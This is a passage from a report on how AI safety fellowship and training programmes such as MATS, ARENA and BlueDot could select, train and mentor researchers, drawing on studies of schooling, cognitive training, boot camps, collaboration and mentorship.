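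A programme with room for another 120 people should therefore compare admitting 120 researchers with admitting 60 researchers and 60 people for other roles, chosen by tests of those roles. MATS moved in this direction by adding a founding and field-building track for autumn 2026. Zurek found very little public evidence on how many founders or policy staff the field needs, so it would be sensible to admit only a few people for these roles at first and see whether they get hired.

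### Trial periods

A programme can admit more people for a short time and keep the best, instead of deciding everything from applications. Some organisations suggested four-week work trials to MATS. They thought these trials would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

Suppose a ten-week programme admits 240 people and keeps the best 120 after four weeks. If performance in the trial correlates at 0.5 with later output, and is related to the application score only through that output, those who stay will produce 2.19 times as much as the average applicant. The 120 people with the highest application scores would produce 1.77 times as much as the average applicant. But the 120 people who leave will have used as many weeks as 48 full fellowships. Using those weeks to admit 168 people for the full programme, with no trial, would lead to about 8%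 more total output, if people who leave after four weeks gain nothing. The trial would have to correlate at about 0.7 with later output to match that total.

Four weeks may not be enough for that. The same interviewees said that even three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. A trial makes more sense when supervision or jobs will be scarce later, because then the quality of each person who continues matters more than the number trained.

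It also makes more sense when the first stage is cheap. SPAR can serve as a first stage, since people take part remotely while they study or work, and a programme like MATS can then judge them partly by what they produced. Someone with a full-time job and children may not have the spare hours, so applicants should also be able to get in without doing the first stage.

### Lotteries among near-equal applicants

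When many applicants look about equally good, a programme can choose among them at random. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. Suppose a programme with 120 places admits its top 60 applicants directly and picks the other 60 at random from the next 120. This would reduce the cohort's total output by less than 2% at a validity of 0.3, and by less than 3% at a validity of 0.5.

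In return, staff wouldn't spend hours choosing between applicants they can't really tell apart, and small biases in their judgement would matter less. The programme could also use the draw to measure its own effects. Zurek suggests telling strong applicants who miss out about similar programmes, or letting them skip the first round there. Kairos is building a shared database of promising candidates for the same purpose, although sharing scores as well as names could lead other programmes to repeat one programme's mistake about an applicant.

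The main objection to a lottery is that two people can be equally able without being equally useful to a particular mentor. SPAR's mentors look for specific skills, and an able applicant may lack them. Each mentor should therefore list everyone they would be happy to supervise, and the program should draw participants from that list. MATS could have done this in summer 2026 by giving mentors their first choices and drawing the remaining fellows from the other people they had ranked.

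## Deciding which traits and skills to train

Training can make people slightly more intelligent, conscientious or persistent, but probably not enough to make them noticeably better researchers. Research skills are a better target, though it's doubtful that short courses teach them well. The most careful study of boot camps for PhD students found no benefit, and no one has shown that the best-known AI safety courses do better.

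The value of training a trait depends on how far the training changes it and how much the trait affects output:

gain in output = change in the trait × effect of the trait on output

If a course makes people half an SD more conscientious, and each extra SD of conscientiousness raises output by 0.1 SD, the course will raise output by 0.05 SD. By comparison, if a programme chooses the best 120 of 2,200 applicants using a selection method with a predictive validity of 0.3, the fellows' output will average 0.61 SD above the pool's. The correlation between a trait and output is only a rough guide to the trait's effect on output.

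### Raising intelligence

Staying at school longer raises IQ scores. More intelligent children also tend to stay longer, so simply comparing graduates with early school-leavers would exaggerate the effect. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) therefore pooled only studies that had tried to avoid this problem, covering more than 600,000 people.

| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | IQ points gained per extra year | Average age when tested |
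|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for an IQ test taken earlier in life | 1.2 | 63 |
| Used a law that kept people at school longer | 2.1 | 48 |
| Compared children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

In the 1960s, a Norwegian reform added two years of compulsory schooling, starting at different times in different municipalities. One study used these differences in timing to find that each extra year raised men's scores on a later army test by about 3.7 IQ points.

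In the studies of new laws, the gain was about as large at age 71 as at age 18. The gain among children is the largest in the table, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed such children into adulthood. Nearly half of the children's tests also covered school subjects such as reading and arithmetic.

Fellowship organizers can't expect gains like these. A fellowship lasts months, and most fellows already have a degree, whereas the laws mainly affected people who would otherwise have left school as early as possible. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also knew of no study that tested whether the extra IQ points improve people's later work. Even if they do, a year of schooling adds only two points, or 0.13 SD. If each SD of IQ raises output by 0.2 SD, that year would raise output by about 0.03 SD.

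Newer natural experiments have found mixed effects of schooling. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used changes in school-leaving ages and found that more schooling made people better at finding their way in a video game. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) used the 1972 British reform that raised the leaving age from 15 to 16, and found no lasting difference in brain scans. Schooling may teach skills and habits of thought that help on many tests without changing brain structure.

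Brain-training programmes promise faster improvement. Psychologists call it near transfer when practice helps with similar tasks, and far transfer when it helps with quite different ones. For example, learning analytic geometry should help with calculus, but there is no obvious reason why learning Latin grammar would.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli et al., 2019) combined meta-analyses of memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games. Memory exercises improved performance on other memory tests. But there was no benefit for abilities such as reasoning or language after comparing trainees with people who had done some other activity and correcting for failed studies being published less often. Many of the early positive results were probably flukes, because the typical study had only about 20 people per group. A study needs about 175 per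 group to have a good chance of detecting a realistic effect of 0.3 SD.

Later work supports this. *Cognitive Training*, a review of the field, puts the overall effect of far transfer at zero, with little or no real difference between types of training. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, found a lasting effect on untrained abilities of 0.02 SD in five trials with 397 people with mild cognitive impairment. Most of these studies were not about research, but they suggest that a programme should have fellows practise tasks as close as possible to the research it wants them to do.

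### Making people more conscientious

Interventions can change people's scores on personality questionnaires. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) pooled 207 studies that measured people's traits before and after an intervention, usually psychotherapy. The average change was 0.37 SD over about 24 weeks, and it lasted after the treatment ended. People became much less neurotic but only about 0.2 SD more conscientious. Many were patients, and someone recovering from depression may become more organised simply because they feel better.

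*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested a smartphone app on 1,523 adults who wanted to change their personality. Each person chose a trait to change, and becoming more conscientious was one of the most popular goals. The app coached them through small exercises for three months. By the end, they reported changes of about half an SD in the direction they wanted, and these were still there three months later. People on a waiting list changed less during the month they waited than people already using the app.

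People who have spent three months using an app to become more orderly want to believe that it worked, while people on a waiting list have no reason to think they have changed. Stieger and colleagues therefore also asked friends, relatives and partners, who noticed a change in people who wanted more of a trait but not in people who wanted less of one. This makes it less likely that the users imagined the whole change, although many of the observers probably knew about the app.

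Neither study measured whether people did better work. Conscientiousness correlated with output at 0.08 among the Chinese academics Feng and colleagues studied. If that correlation is entirely causal, raising conscientiousness by half an SD would raise output by 0.04 SD. The true effect may be larger because the academics had already been heavily selected, but even if it is more than twice as large, the gain would be only about 0.1 SD. A fellow who keeps missing deadlines may need help planning the next month's work, which doesn't require changing their personality.

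### Teaching persistence

The best trials on grit took place in schools. *Ever Failed, Try Again, Succeed Better* (Alan, Boneva and Ertac, 2019) randomly assigned Turkish primary schools to have their teachers give lessons on setting goals, making an effort and learning from failure. The researchers observed the children's behaviour instead of relying on a questionnaire. Children who had taken the lessons more often chose a hard task with a larger reward over an easy task with a small one, and were more likely to keep trying after they failed. Two and a half years later, they scored about 0.2 SD higher than other children on a maths test.

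A nationwide trial in North Macedonia had more mixed results. Santos, Petrovska and colleagues (2022), in *Can Grit Be Taught?*, report that lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds made pupils describe themselves as more persevering and raised disadvantaged pupils' grades by up to 0.28 SD. But the lessons lowered consistency of interest, the other half of the grit score. This may not matter much for research, since consistency predicted little in earlier studies.

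Fellows differ from these pupils because someone who has finished a physics degree has probably already learned that effort can make them better at maths, which many children have never heard. Nobody seems to have tested similar lessons on researchers. A mentor can still use the idea behind the lessons, for example by describing their own failed projects or by asking a fellow what a failed experiment has ruled out.

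### Boot camps for PhD students

The evidence on teaching research skills directly is better, but discouraging. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (2017), Feldon, Jeong and colleagues followed 294 life sciences PhD students at 53 American institutions through their first two years. Forty-eight had attended a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a summer programme of four to eight weeks. The most common subjects were data analysis, programming, experimental design and academic writing.

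Students handed in research proposals or reports they had written alone, once before the doctorate and again at the end of each year. Two experts scored each one on ten skills without knowing who had written it. The skills included framing a testable hypothesis, designing an experiment and recognising a study's limitations. Feldon and colleagues also counted publications and asked students how confident they were in their skills and how much they felt part of the research community.

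The study made 115 comparisons between students who had attended the courses and students who hadn't. About six should have looked significant by chance, but in the main analysis only two did, and both favoured the students who had not attended. Neither remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The two groups were nearly identical on the skills that the courses most often taught.

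The study had only 48 participants, so each comparison could be off by about 0.3 SD in either direction, and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Students weren't assigned at random, and universities may have sent those who most needed help, although adjusting for earlier research experience and background made no difference. The experts scored written research, so a student who had learned to write better code might have got no credit for it. But the results make a large, lasting benefit unlikely.

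Students in other studies had praised such courses, but Feldon and colleagues argue that people mistake a course's intensity for its effectiveness. In one comparison, students who took a statistics course over six months understood the subject better than those who covered the same material in eight weeks, though learners often feel that the concentrated version teaches them more. A course on experimental design may also come too early for many doctoral students, who don't seem to improve much at designing experiments or analysing data until they can use the literature and frame a hypothesis.

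Word and several other workshop organisers responded to this result in *When Do Workshops Work?* (2017). In *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (2023), Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues acknowledged that unsolved problems limit how well such training works, and made 14 recommendations for improving it.

Several AI safety courses are about as long as those in the study. ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day boot camps, ARBOx in Oxford lasts two weeks and ARENA lasts up to five weeks. They may work better than the courses in the study because they can focus on programming exercises, where participants see immediately whether their code runs. But organisers can't infer this from participants' enthusiasm.

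### What seems to build research skill

In *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (2019), Feldon's group also reported that junior students were more than four times as likely to improve if postdocs and senior students took an active part in laboratory discussions. The professor's involvement made no clear difference. This wasn't an experiment, and laboratories with lively discussions may also attract better students. Still, postdocs may be better able than professors to explain a problem in the lab because they have dealt with it more recently.

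Teaching may help as well. Feldon and colleagues' *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (2011) compared graduate students who both taught and did research with others who only did research. Over a year, those who taught improved more at framing hypotheses and designing experiments, judging by proposals they wrote at the start and end. The students weren't randomly assigned to teach either, but a fellowship could easily try this by having fellows criticise each other's experimental plans every week or explain a method to newcomers.

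The number of hours someone has practised matters less than many people think. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled studies of performance and deliberate practice, which means structured work on one's weaknesses, ideally with feedback. Practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sport, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The figure for professions could be low even if lawyers and scientists need practice, because professionals have all practised a great deal, their performance is hard to measure, and people remember their hours badly. Still, the results suggest that a programme shouldn't expect much from extra hours alone.

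### Writing routines and grant coaching

The psychologist Robert Boice tested writing routines in 1983 on 27 academics who struggled to write. One group avoided all writing that wasn't urgent, another wrote when they felt inspired, and a third had to write in every scheduled session or send money to an organisation they disliked. The third group wrote about three and a half times as many pages as the second and reported more new ideas. The trial was small and lasted only weeks, and page counts are a poor measure of a paper's quality, especially now that AI can write the pages.

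There is also some evidence that writing courses, support groups and coaches help academics publish more. *Publish or Perish* (McGrail, Rickard and Jones, 2006) reviewed 17 studies and found that publication rates rose in all of them. But few of the studies had a good comparison group, and academics who join a writing group have often recently collected results to write up, so they might have published more anyway.

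*Variations of a group coaching intervention* (Weber-Main, Engler and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that randomly assigned early-career biomedical researchers to one of four versions of group coaching on grant proposals. Because all the participants were coached, the trial can show which version works best but not whether coaching is better than none.

A programme needs almost no resources to run a weekly writing session, so this evidence is enough to justify trying one. It would probably most help fellows who have results but keep putting off writing the paper.

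### What ARENA teaches and measures

ARENA's eighth course ran from May to June 2026. It received 571 applications, and 26 people finished it. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and evaluations of language models, and participants spend the last week on a project. They mostly program in pairs, with teaching assistants nearby.

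Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before the course and on its last day. They also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each topic equally well on their own.

| Topic, one week each | Self-rating before | Self-rating after | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
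| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The participants almost certainly learned something from weeks of full-time programming with expert help. But we can't tell how much from the ratings, because people judge their own learning poorly, especially after an intensive course. Nobody knows how much the participants will remember in six months.

The estimates of time saved are also hard to interpret. They add up to 9.6 weeks and cover only the four weeks of teaching, but ARENA compares them with all five weeks of the course. One participant thought speed wasn't the main benefit, and said the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Without ARENA, people like that would do no study at all, rather than ten weeks alone, so the course could be worth much more to them than the estimates suggest. It could be worth less to someone who would have started a fellowship that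 summer anyway.

The career results are weak evidence about the effect of the course. Six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of them said this had come about through being at ARENA. Eight of the 26 participants had come to the course from AI safety work or another fellowship.

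Enjoyment is no substitute for these measures. Participants gave the fifth course 9.3 out of 10, the sixth 8.9, the seventh 9.7 and the eighth 8.8. Yet during the seventh course people became only 0.4 points more confident that AI safety was the right field for them, compared with 1.3 points during the eighth. (The seventh group may have been surer to begin with.)

ARENA could measure skills directly with little effort. Participants' confidence that they could build a simple transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, rose from 6.6 to 9.2. Staff could ask them to build one on the first day, on the last day and six months later, and have someone score the code without knowing when it was written. They could also split each course's participants into two halves at random, teach each half a different new topic, and test everyone on both. With 26 people, this would reliably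 detect only gains of about 1.1 SD or more on each topic. Over four courses of this size, it would detect gains of about half an SD, which good teaching ought to achieve.

In their feedback, several ARENA participants said they got only about halfway through the interpretability material, and those who wanted a longer course mostly wanted time to consolidate what they had learned. That fits the research on spacing, so ARENA might do better to cut some topics or set follow-up exercises over the few months after the course. Working with AI coding agents was among the topics participants requested most often. As AI takes over more of the programming, a course should probably spend less time on writing code and more on checking it.

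### What BlueDot teaches and measures

BlueDot Impact works on a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 alumni. Its online courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one week or part-time over several. Most people start with a course on where AI is heading and what could go wrong, then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. They read and discuss the material in small groups, so the courses teach knowledge of the field more than research skill. An optional project sprint is closer to research. BlueDot Impact reports that one sprint participant tested whether a method for spotting high-stakes conversations in English also worked in Indonesian, and found that it lost only about 1% of its accuracy.

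BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but Thomas-Walters (2026) points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it reached the figure. *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?*, the paper in which Thomas-Walters makes this point, examined 17 programmes, including ARENA. None had published a comparison of their participants with similar people who didn't take part.

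An older analysis, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, is more informative. It traced 342 participants through their online profiles and a survey. Only 18 were working on AI safety when they joined, and 123 were doing so more or less full time by early 2024. But BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the 123 would not have been doing so without the course. That estimate relies partly on what participants said, and the whole field grew quickly over those years.

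BlueDot's current admissions process makes the problem harder. It rejects more than half of applicants to its introductory course and looks for people who are already applying for jobs, going to events or building things. Many such people would probably have found work in the field anyway. Its newer *Context Week*, a four-day residential event for 24 people in 2026, was described as an experiment, but the published account lists only what participants did.

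The courses may still be useful despite these gaps, mainly by helping people decide whether to enter the field. Someone who finds out in 30 hours that they dislike the work has saved themselves a year. But a fellowship shouldn't treat a certificate from either organisation as proof of research skill, and can ask to see the applicant's project instead.

### Which skills deserve the time

The table shows what is known about prediction and about training. The evidence in the two columns often comes from different groups of people, so the table is only a rough guide.

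| Trait or skill | How well it predicts research output | How far training can change it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Weakly: test scores correlate at 0.1 to 0.2 with papers and citations | One to five IQ points per year of school; nothing lasting from brain training | Selection, with modest weight |
| Conscientiousness | Hardly at all among academics (-0.03 to 0.08) | 0.2 to 0.5 SD, mostly by self-report | Screening out serious unreliability |
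| Persistence | Unclear: 0.27 among surgeons, none among students | Lasting gains in children; untested in researchers | Selection through references; support when projects get stuck |
| Subject knowledge | About 0.2 with papers, from GRE subject tests | Probably a lot, but courses rarely test it | Training |
| Programming | About 0.1 with mentors' ratings | Probably a lot, but courses rarely test it | A basic standard at admission, then training |
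| Designing and judging experiments | Little direct evidence | No gain from short boot camps; possible gains from active laboratories and teaching | Both |
| Research taste | Predicts whom mentors choose; later output unknown | Apparently untested | Both, as an experiment |
| Finishing and writing up | No direct evidence, but nobody publishes without it | Large gains in one tiny trial | Training |

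A programme shouldn't neglect the skills in the lower half just because their correlations are weak. If Shockley was right, one serious weakness can hold back a researcher who is good at everything else. A fellow who writes up only three of ten worthwhile results would publish twice as much if a research manager got them to write up six, but the same help would do little for a fellow who already writes up all of theirs. A programme should therefore spend the first week finding out what each fellow is worst at, perhaps with a small project from question to write-up, instead of giving everyone the same lectures.

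A programme can teach each skill when the fellow's project needs it and return to it several times. A session on statistics is more useful in the week when a fellow has results to analyse, and even more useful if they analyse a second experiment a month later. To practise research taste, fellows could write down what they expect an experiment to show before they run it and what they would do next for each possible result, then compare notes with a more experienced researcher. Nobody has shown that this improves judgement, but it takes ten minutes and gives fellows feedback on the decisions they will have to make as independent researchers.

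## Placing people with mentors and collaborators

Scientists who publish a lot have far more co-authors than those who publish little, but more collaboration wouldn't necessarily make everyone publish more. Part of the correlation comes from how people count papers, and part from successful scientists attracting partners. Working with someone who has good ideas on the same subject does seem to help. A programme should therefore take most care in choosing mentors, then introduce fellows to each other and let them decide whether to work together.

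### Why productive scientists have more co-authors

*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) studied 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a prestigious national fellowship. The number of papers each researcher had published correlated at 0.74 with their number of different co-authors, with both on a logarithmic scale. Intelligence, conscientiousness and grit all correlate much more weakly with output.

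Collaboration may raise output, because partners divide the work and bring skills or equipment that one person lacks. But output may also attract collaborators. Successful scientists win grants, which pay for students and postdocs who become co-authors. Counting also links the two, because each new paper tends to add to a scientist's list of co-authors, and joint papers inflate everyone's paper count. A programme has a reason to encourage collaboration only if collaboration itself raises output.

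In *The impact of research collaboration on scientific productivity*, Lee and Bozeman (2005) studied 443 scientists at American university research centres. Those with more collaborators published clearly more papers when every author got full credit for a joint paper. When co-authors split the credit (fractional counting), the number of collaborators no longer significantly predicted output. This suggests that the counting method explains much of the correlation, but a sample of this size could miss a modest benefit, and a count of papers doesn't measure whether the joint ones were better.

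*Does Co-authorship Lead to Higher Academic Productivity?* (Ductor, 2015) measured economists' output from 1970 to 2011 by multiplying each article's length by its journal's quality, then dividing by the number of authors. The same economist produced less in periods when they co-authored a larger share of their articles. But collaboration could look harmful even if it helped, because economists who are short of ideas may accept any joint project, and those with a very good idea may work on it alone.

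To get around this, Ductor looked for something that makes it easier to find a partner but doesn't otherwise affect output. He took the co-authors of each economist's earlier co-authors and measured how much their topics had overlapped with the economist's several years before. People often meet new partners through old ones, and they need some shared interests to work together. When he used only the changes in collaboration that this overlap predicted, writing with others raised output, even after he divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors.

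The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Taken literally, the estimate means that an economist who switched from writing everything alone to writing everything with others would produce more than five times as much. It was about half as large on a logarithmic scale when Ductor measured output over two years instead of five. A fashionable topic could give an economist more potential co-authors and make publication easier, although the results were similar when he allowed for differences between fields. The main analysis also leaves out the first six years of each career, so it covers few people at the career stage of most fellows.

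Ductor also found signs that economists whose first article was among the best quarter gained more from co-authorship than those whose first article was among the worst, though the difference was only borderline. Economists also produced less when their co-authors were busy with many other papers. A busy co-author has less time for the joint project, which leaves more of the work to the other author.

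*The relationship among research productivity, research collaboration, and their determinants* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Murgia, 2017) followed 16,823 Italian professors over four three-year periods from 2001 to 2012. It tested both whether professors' collaboration in one period predicted their output in the next and whether their output predicted their later collaboration. It measured output by citations, adjusted for field and divided among each paper's co-authors. Only 3% of the average professor's papers had a single author, so the study concerns whom people work with rather than whether they work with anyone.

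Both effects existed, but they were small. If a professor went from writing none of their papers with colleagues at the same university to writing all of them that way, their output in the next period would rise by about a tenth of the field's average. Working with people elsewhere in Italy brought a slightly smaller gain, and working with foreign partners brought no clear gain. In the other direction, if a professor's output rose by an amount equal to the field's average, the share of their papers written with university colleagues would rise by only half a percentage point. These estimates assume that no unmeasured change, such as a new grant, affected both output and collaboration.

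The lack of a gain from foreign partners is surprising, because papers with foreign authors look better in simple comparisons. In Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa's *Research collaboration and productivity* (2009), 49% of Italian papers with foreign partners appeared in journals in the top quarter for impact, compared with 30% of papers written within one university. Strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily. International papers also tend to have more authors, so each author gets a smaller share of the citations.

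### What career totals can show about cause

Frota and colleagues tried to infer the direction of causation from the shape of the data. They reasoned that if one quantity produces another, the second should vary in a simple, regular way around the value predicted from the first. The variation should usually be less regular when the first is predicted from the second.

They began by sorting the researchers by number of papers and looking at how many co-authors the people in each group had. The average rose faster than the number of papers:

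average number of co-authors = 0.33 × (number of papers)^1.3

Researchers with 50 papers therefore had about 53 co-authors on average, and those with 100 papers had about 131. Among researchers with the same number of papers, the number of co-authors roughly followed a geometric distribution, in which small values are the most common and the standard deviation almost equals the mean. When Frota and colleagues instead grouped researchers by number of co-authors, the number of papers did not follow this distribution.

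They then tested this difference with simulations. They split the researchers into 100 groups by number of papers and replaced the real co-author counts in each group with random draws from a geometric distribution with the same mean. If the simple pattern is right, the real data should differ from a simulation about as much as two simulations differ from each other. The real data differed less than a second simulation did in 40% of runs, which is consistent with the pattern. When they instead grouped researchers by number of co-authors and simulated the number of papers, this happened in only 1% of runs. They concluded that output driving collaboration fits the data much better than collaboration driving output.

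They also compared researchers at different career stages. Papers were distributed steadily more unequally among researchers further from their PhD, as one would expect if cumulative advantage works mainly through publications. Co-authors were distributed more unequally than papers overall, but that inequality didn't rise as steadily with career stage.

In the exact and earth sciences and in engineering, the test rejected the idea that collaboration drives output, and it nearly did so in biology. In medicine, agriculture, the social sciences and the humanities, it couldn't distinguish collaboration driving output from output driving collaboration. It didn't favour collaboration as the driver in any discipline.

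Frota and colleagues call their method "deliberately lightweight", and their study is weak evidence about what a programme should do. They used only career totals, so they couldn't see whether the papers or the co-authors came first. They also didn't run an experiment that changed researchers' collaborators. Their sample included only researchers who had already won a competitive fellowship, and they gave every author full credit for each paper.

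The test may also favour their conclusion. It compares both quantities with a geometric distribution, but the number of papers varies too little to fit one. Across the whole sample, the curve that Frota and colleagues fitted gives a standard deviation of only about 87% of the mean, and the ratio is lower still among people with similar numbers of co-authors. The number of papers could therefore fail the test even if collaboration had produced it. They answer that using the same simple standard for both directions makes the difference visible, but a difference in how much two quantities vary doesn't necessarily show which caused the other.

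These studies give a programme little reason to prefer applicants with many co-authors, since they may have many co-authors just because they have written many papers. The studies are less useful for deciding whether a particular partner would help a particular person. Testing that requires an event that changes people's partners without their choosing it.

### When a star scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the co-authors, at American medical schools, of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. On average, these eminent scientists died at 57, after publishing 139 papers, and each had about 47 such co-authors. The study matched each co-author with a scientist of similar career stage and past output who had worked with an eminent scientist who didn't die.

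After the star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. For someone who publishes four papers a year, that is one paper fewer every three to five years. Across the star's 47 co-authors, the loss equals the output of two to four scientists.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Output fell most among people who worked on topics close to the star's, and among the co-authors of the most cited stars. Losing help with current projects was probably not the main reason, because recent co-authors suffered only slightly more than others, and that difference could have been chance. Losing a powerful ally doesn't seem to explain the drop either, since it was no worse when the star was well connected to the main funder of medical research.

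The people in this study were established faculty, so it can't show how much a student gains from a star. Fabian Waldinger's research on Nazi Germany covers both faculty and students. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, and some departments lost several leading scientists while others lost none. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that when the dismissals lowered faculty quality by one standard deviation, mathematics PhD students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely to eventually become full professors.

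In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that losing colleagues in the same department, even very eminent ones, made no detectable difference to the output of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who had kept their posts. Newcomers, unlike established scientists, seem to depend on the quality of the senior people around them. The disruption of losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis may explain some of the students' losses, but it would hardly explain lasting effects on who became a professor.

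Stars can also hold a field back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star died young, the star's collaborators published less in the star's field, while other scientists published more. The working-paper version, which covered 452 stars, puts the increase among these outsiders at 8.6%. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and they often came from people new to the field. An early summary, reproduced by the economists' society SIOE, suggests that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leaders while the star is alive.

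An AI safety programme can therefore gain from placing fellows with leading researchers, where they get good ideas early. But it would be unwise to place most fellows with the same few researchers, because fewer people would be left to try approaches those researchers dislike. This risk is greater in a young field, where nobody yet knows which approaches will work.

### Introducing people to each other

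Sharing a building seems to lead to collaboration. Mairesse and Turner (2005), in *Measurement and Explanation of the Intensity of Co-publication in Scientific Research*, found that French physicists published together about 40 times as intensively within a laboratory as between laboratories in the same town. For laboratories in different towns, the distance between them hardly affected co-publication. People in one laboratory also share a subject, equipment and often a boss, so proximity can't explain the whole difference. But a programme that wants its fellows to work together will probably get more collaboration by putting them in one office than in two nearby ones.

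Even people in the same place may not know who would make a good partner. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested this at Harvard Medical School in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017). Researchers interested in a new grant were randomly assigned to 90-minute sessions where they explained their ideas to each other. Two researchers in the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two who weren't, and the effect was larger for people in the same speciality.

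The share of pairs who worked together rose from 0.16% to 0.28%. Both figures are small because almost all pairs of people in a large medical school never work together. A cohort of 120 fellows contains 7,140 possible pairs. At those rates, introducing all the fellows to each other would increase the number of pairs who work together from about 11 to 20. Fellows who spend ten weeks in one office would form more pairs than that without introductions, so the introductions might add less.

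The experiment shows that a short meeting can start a collaboration, but not that the collaboration produces better research. Such a session takes each fellow only an hour and a half, so even a small benefit would justify running one in the first week of a programme.

### Prestigious workplaces

The prestige of the department where computer scientists worked early in their careers predicted how much they went on to publish, while the prestige of the place where they had trained did not. *Productivity, Prominence, and the Effects of Academic Environment* (Way et al., 2019) reports this result for 2,453 early-career researchers at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. The study matched people with similar backgrounds who worked at departments of different prestige, and people in similar jobs who had trained at different places. Researchers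 at famous universities do publish more, but these results suggest that a programme has little reason to favour applicants because they trained at one.

In *Labor Advantages Drive the Greater Productivity of Faculty at Elite Universities* (2022), Sam Zhang and colleagues used data on 78,802 faculty members at 262 American universities to argue that professors at elite universities publish more papers mainly because their universities pay for more graduate students and postdocs. These professors run larger groups and so co-author more papers. Their advantage was much smaller for papers they wrote without members of their group, and it was concentrated in disciplines where research groups usually publish together.

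Zhang and colleagues also found that members of these groups didn't publish substantially more than members of groups elsewhere. A mentor's long publication list may therefore reflect the group's size, and a fellow who joins won't necessarily publish more. What each of the mentor's previous students and fellows produced is a better guide. Neither study randomly assigned people to workplaces, so unrecorded differences could still explain part of the results.

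Researchers care a great deal about prestige. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Success in Science*, surveyed 10,848 Polish scientists and found that they saw publishing in top international journals as central to success. The survey didn't test whether prestige makes anyone more productive, but it suggests that fellows will want to work with well-known mentors, whether or not those mentors are the most helpful.

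### What good mentors do

Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi tried to isolate the effect of the mentor in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (2020), using records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared students of mentors who later won a scientific prize with students of mentors who had similar records at the time but never won one. Since the prize came afterwards, the students couldn't have chosen their mentor because of it.

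The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes, join the National Academy of Sciences, or become stars in their fields. Ma and colleagues think these mentors passed on unwritten knowledge about how to do and present outstanding research. But the best students may have recognized exceptional mentors long before prize committees did, and chosen to work with them. A mentor who has become famous can also nominate former students for prizes.

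The most successful students worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Independence may have helped them, or the most able students may have become independent first. Either way, this is a reason not to treat fellows as assistants on the mentor's project. A newcomer with ten weeks can't invent a research direction from nothing, but can take a question from the mentor and gradually make more of the decisions.

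A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that mentoring works. CeMENT, a two-day workshop run by the American Economic Association, brings female assistant professors of economics together with senior economists. They meet in small groups organised by subject, comment on each other's research and discuss how to publish, get grants and earn tenure. More women applied than the workshop could take, so the organisers chose among them at random.

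Francine Blau and colleagues reported the first results in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (2010). Five years after the 2004 workshop, women who attended had about three more publications than applicants who lost the draw. They also had 0.4 more major federal grants and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. Donna Ginther and colleagues (2020) later found that participants were more likely to stay in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 economics departments.

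These effects are surprisingly large for a two-day program, especially since short boot camps had no measurable effect on PhD students. CeMENT may have worked better because its participants already knew how to do research, got advice on papers they were about to submit, and could stay in touch with their groups afterwards. We can't tell from the trial whether the senior economists, the comments or the new friends caused the effects. Women in economics may also have had less access to informal advice than men. If so, people who already have good advisers would gain less.

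A safety programme could copy the format cheaply. Six months after the fellowship, it could bring former fellows together in groups of five or six with two senior researchers from their area, and ask each fellow to send a draft or research plan in advance. This would reach fellows when many have lost regular contact with their mentor.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who wanted 223 fellows in total. It expected to have 80 fellows. It asked 12 advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and funders to rate the mentor applicants from 1 to 10 and recommend how many fellows each should get. Most advisers rated only people whose work they understood, and the typical applicant got four ratings.

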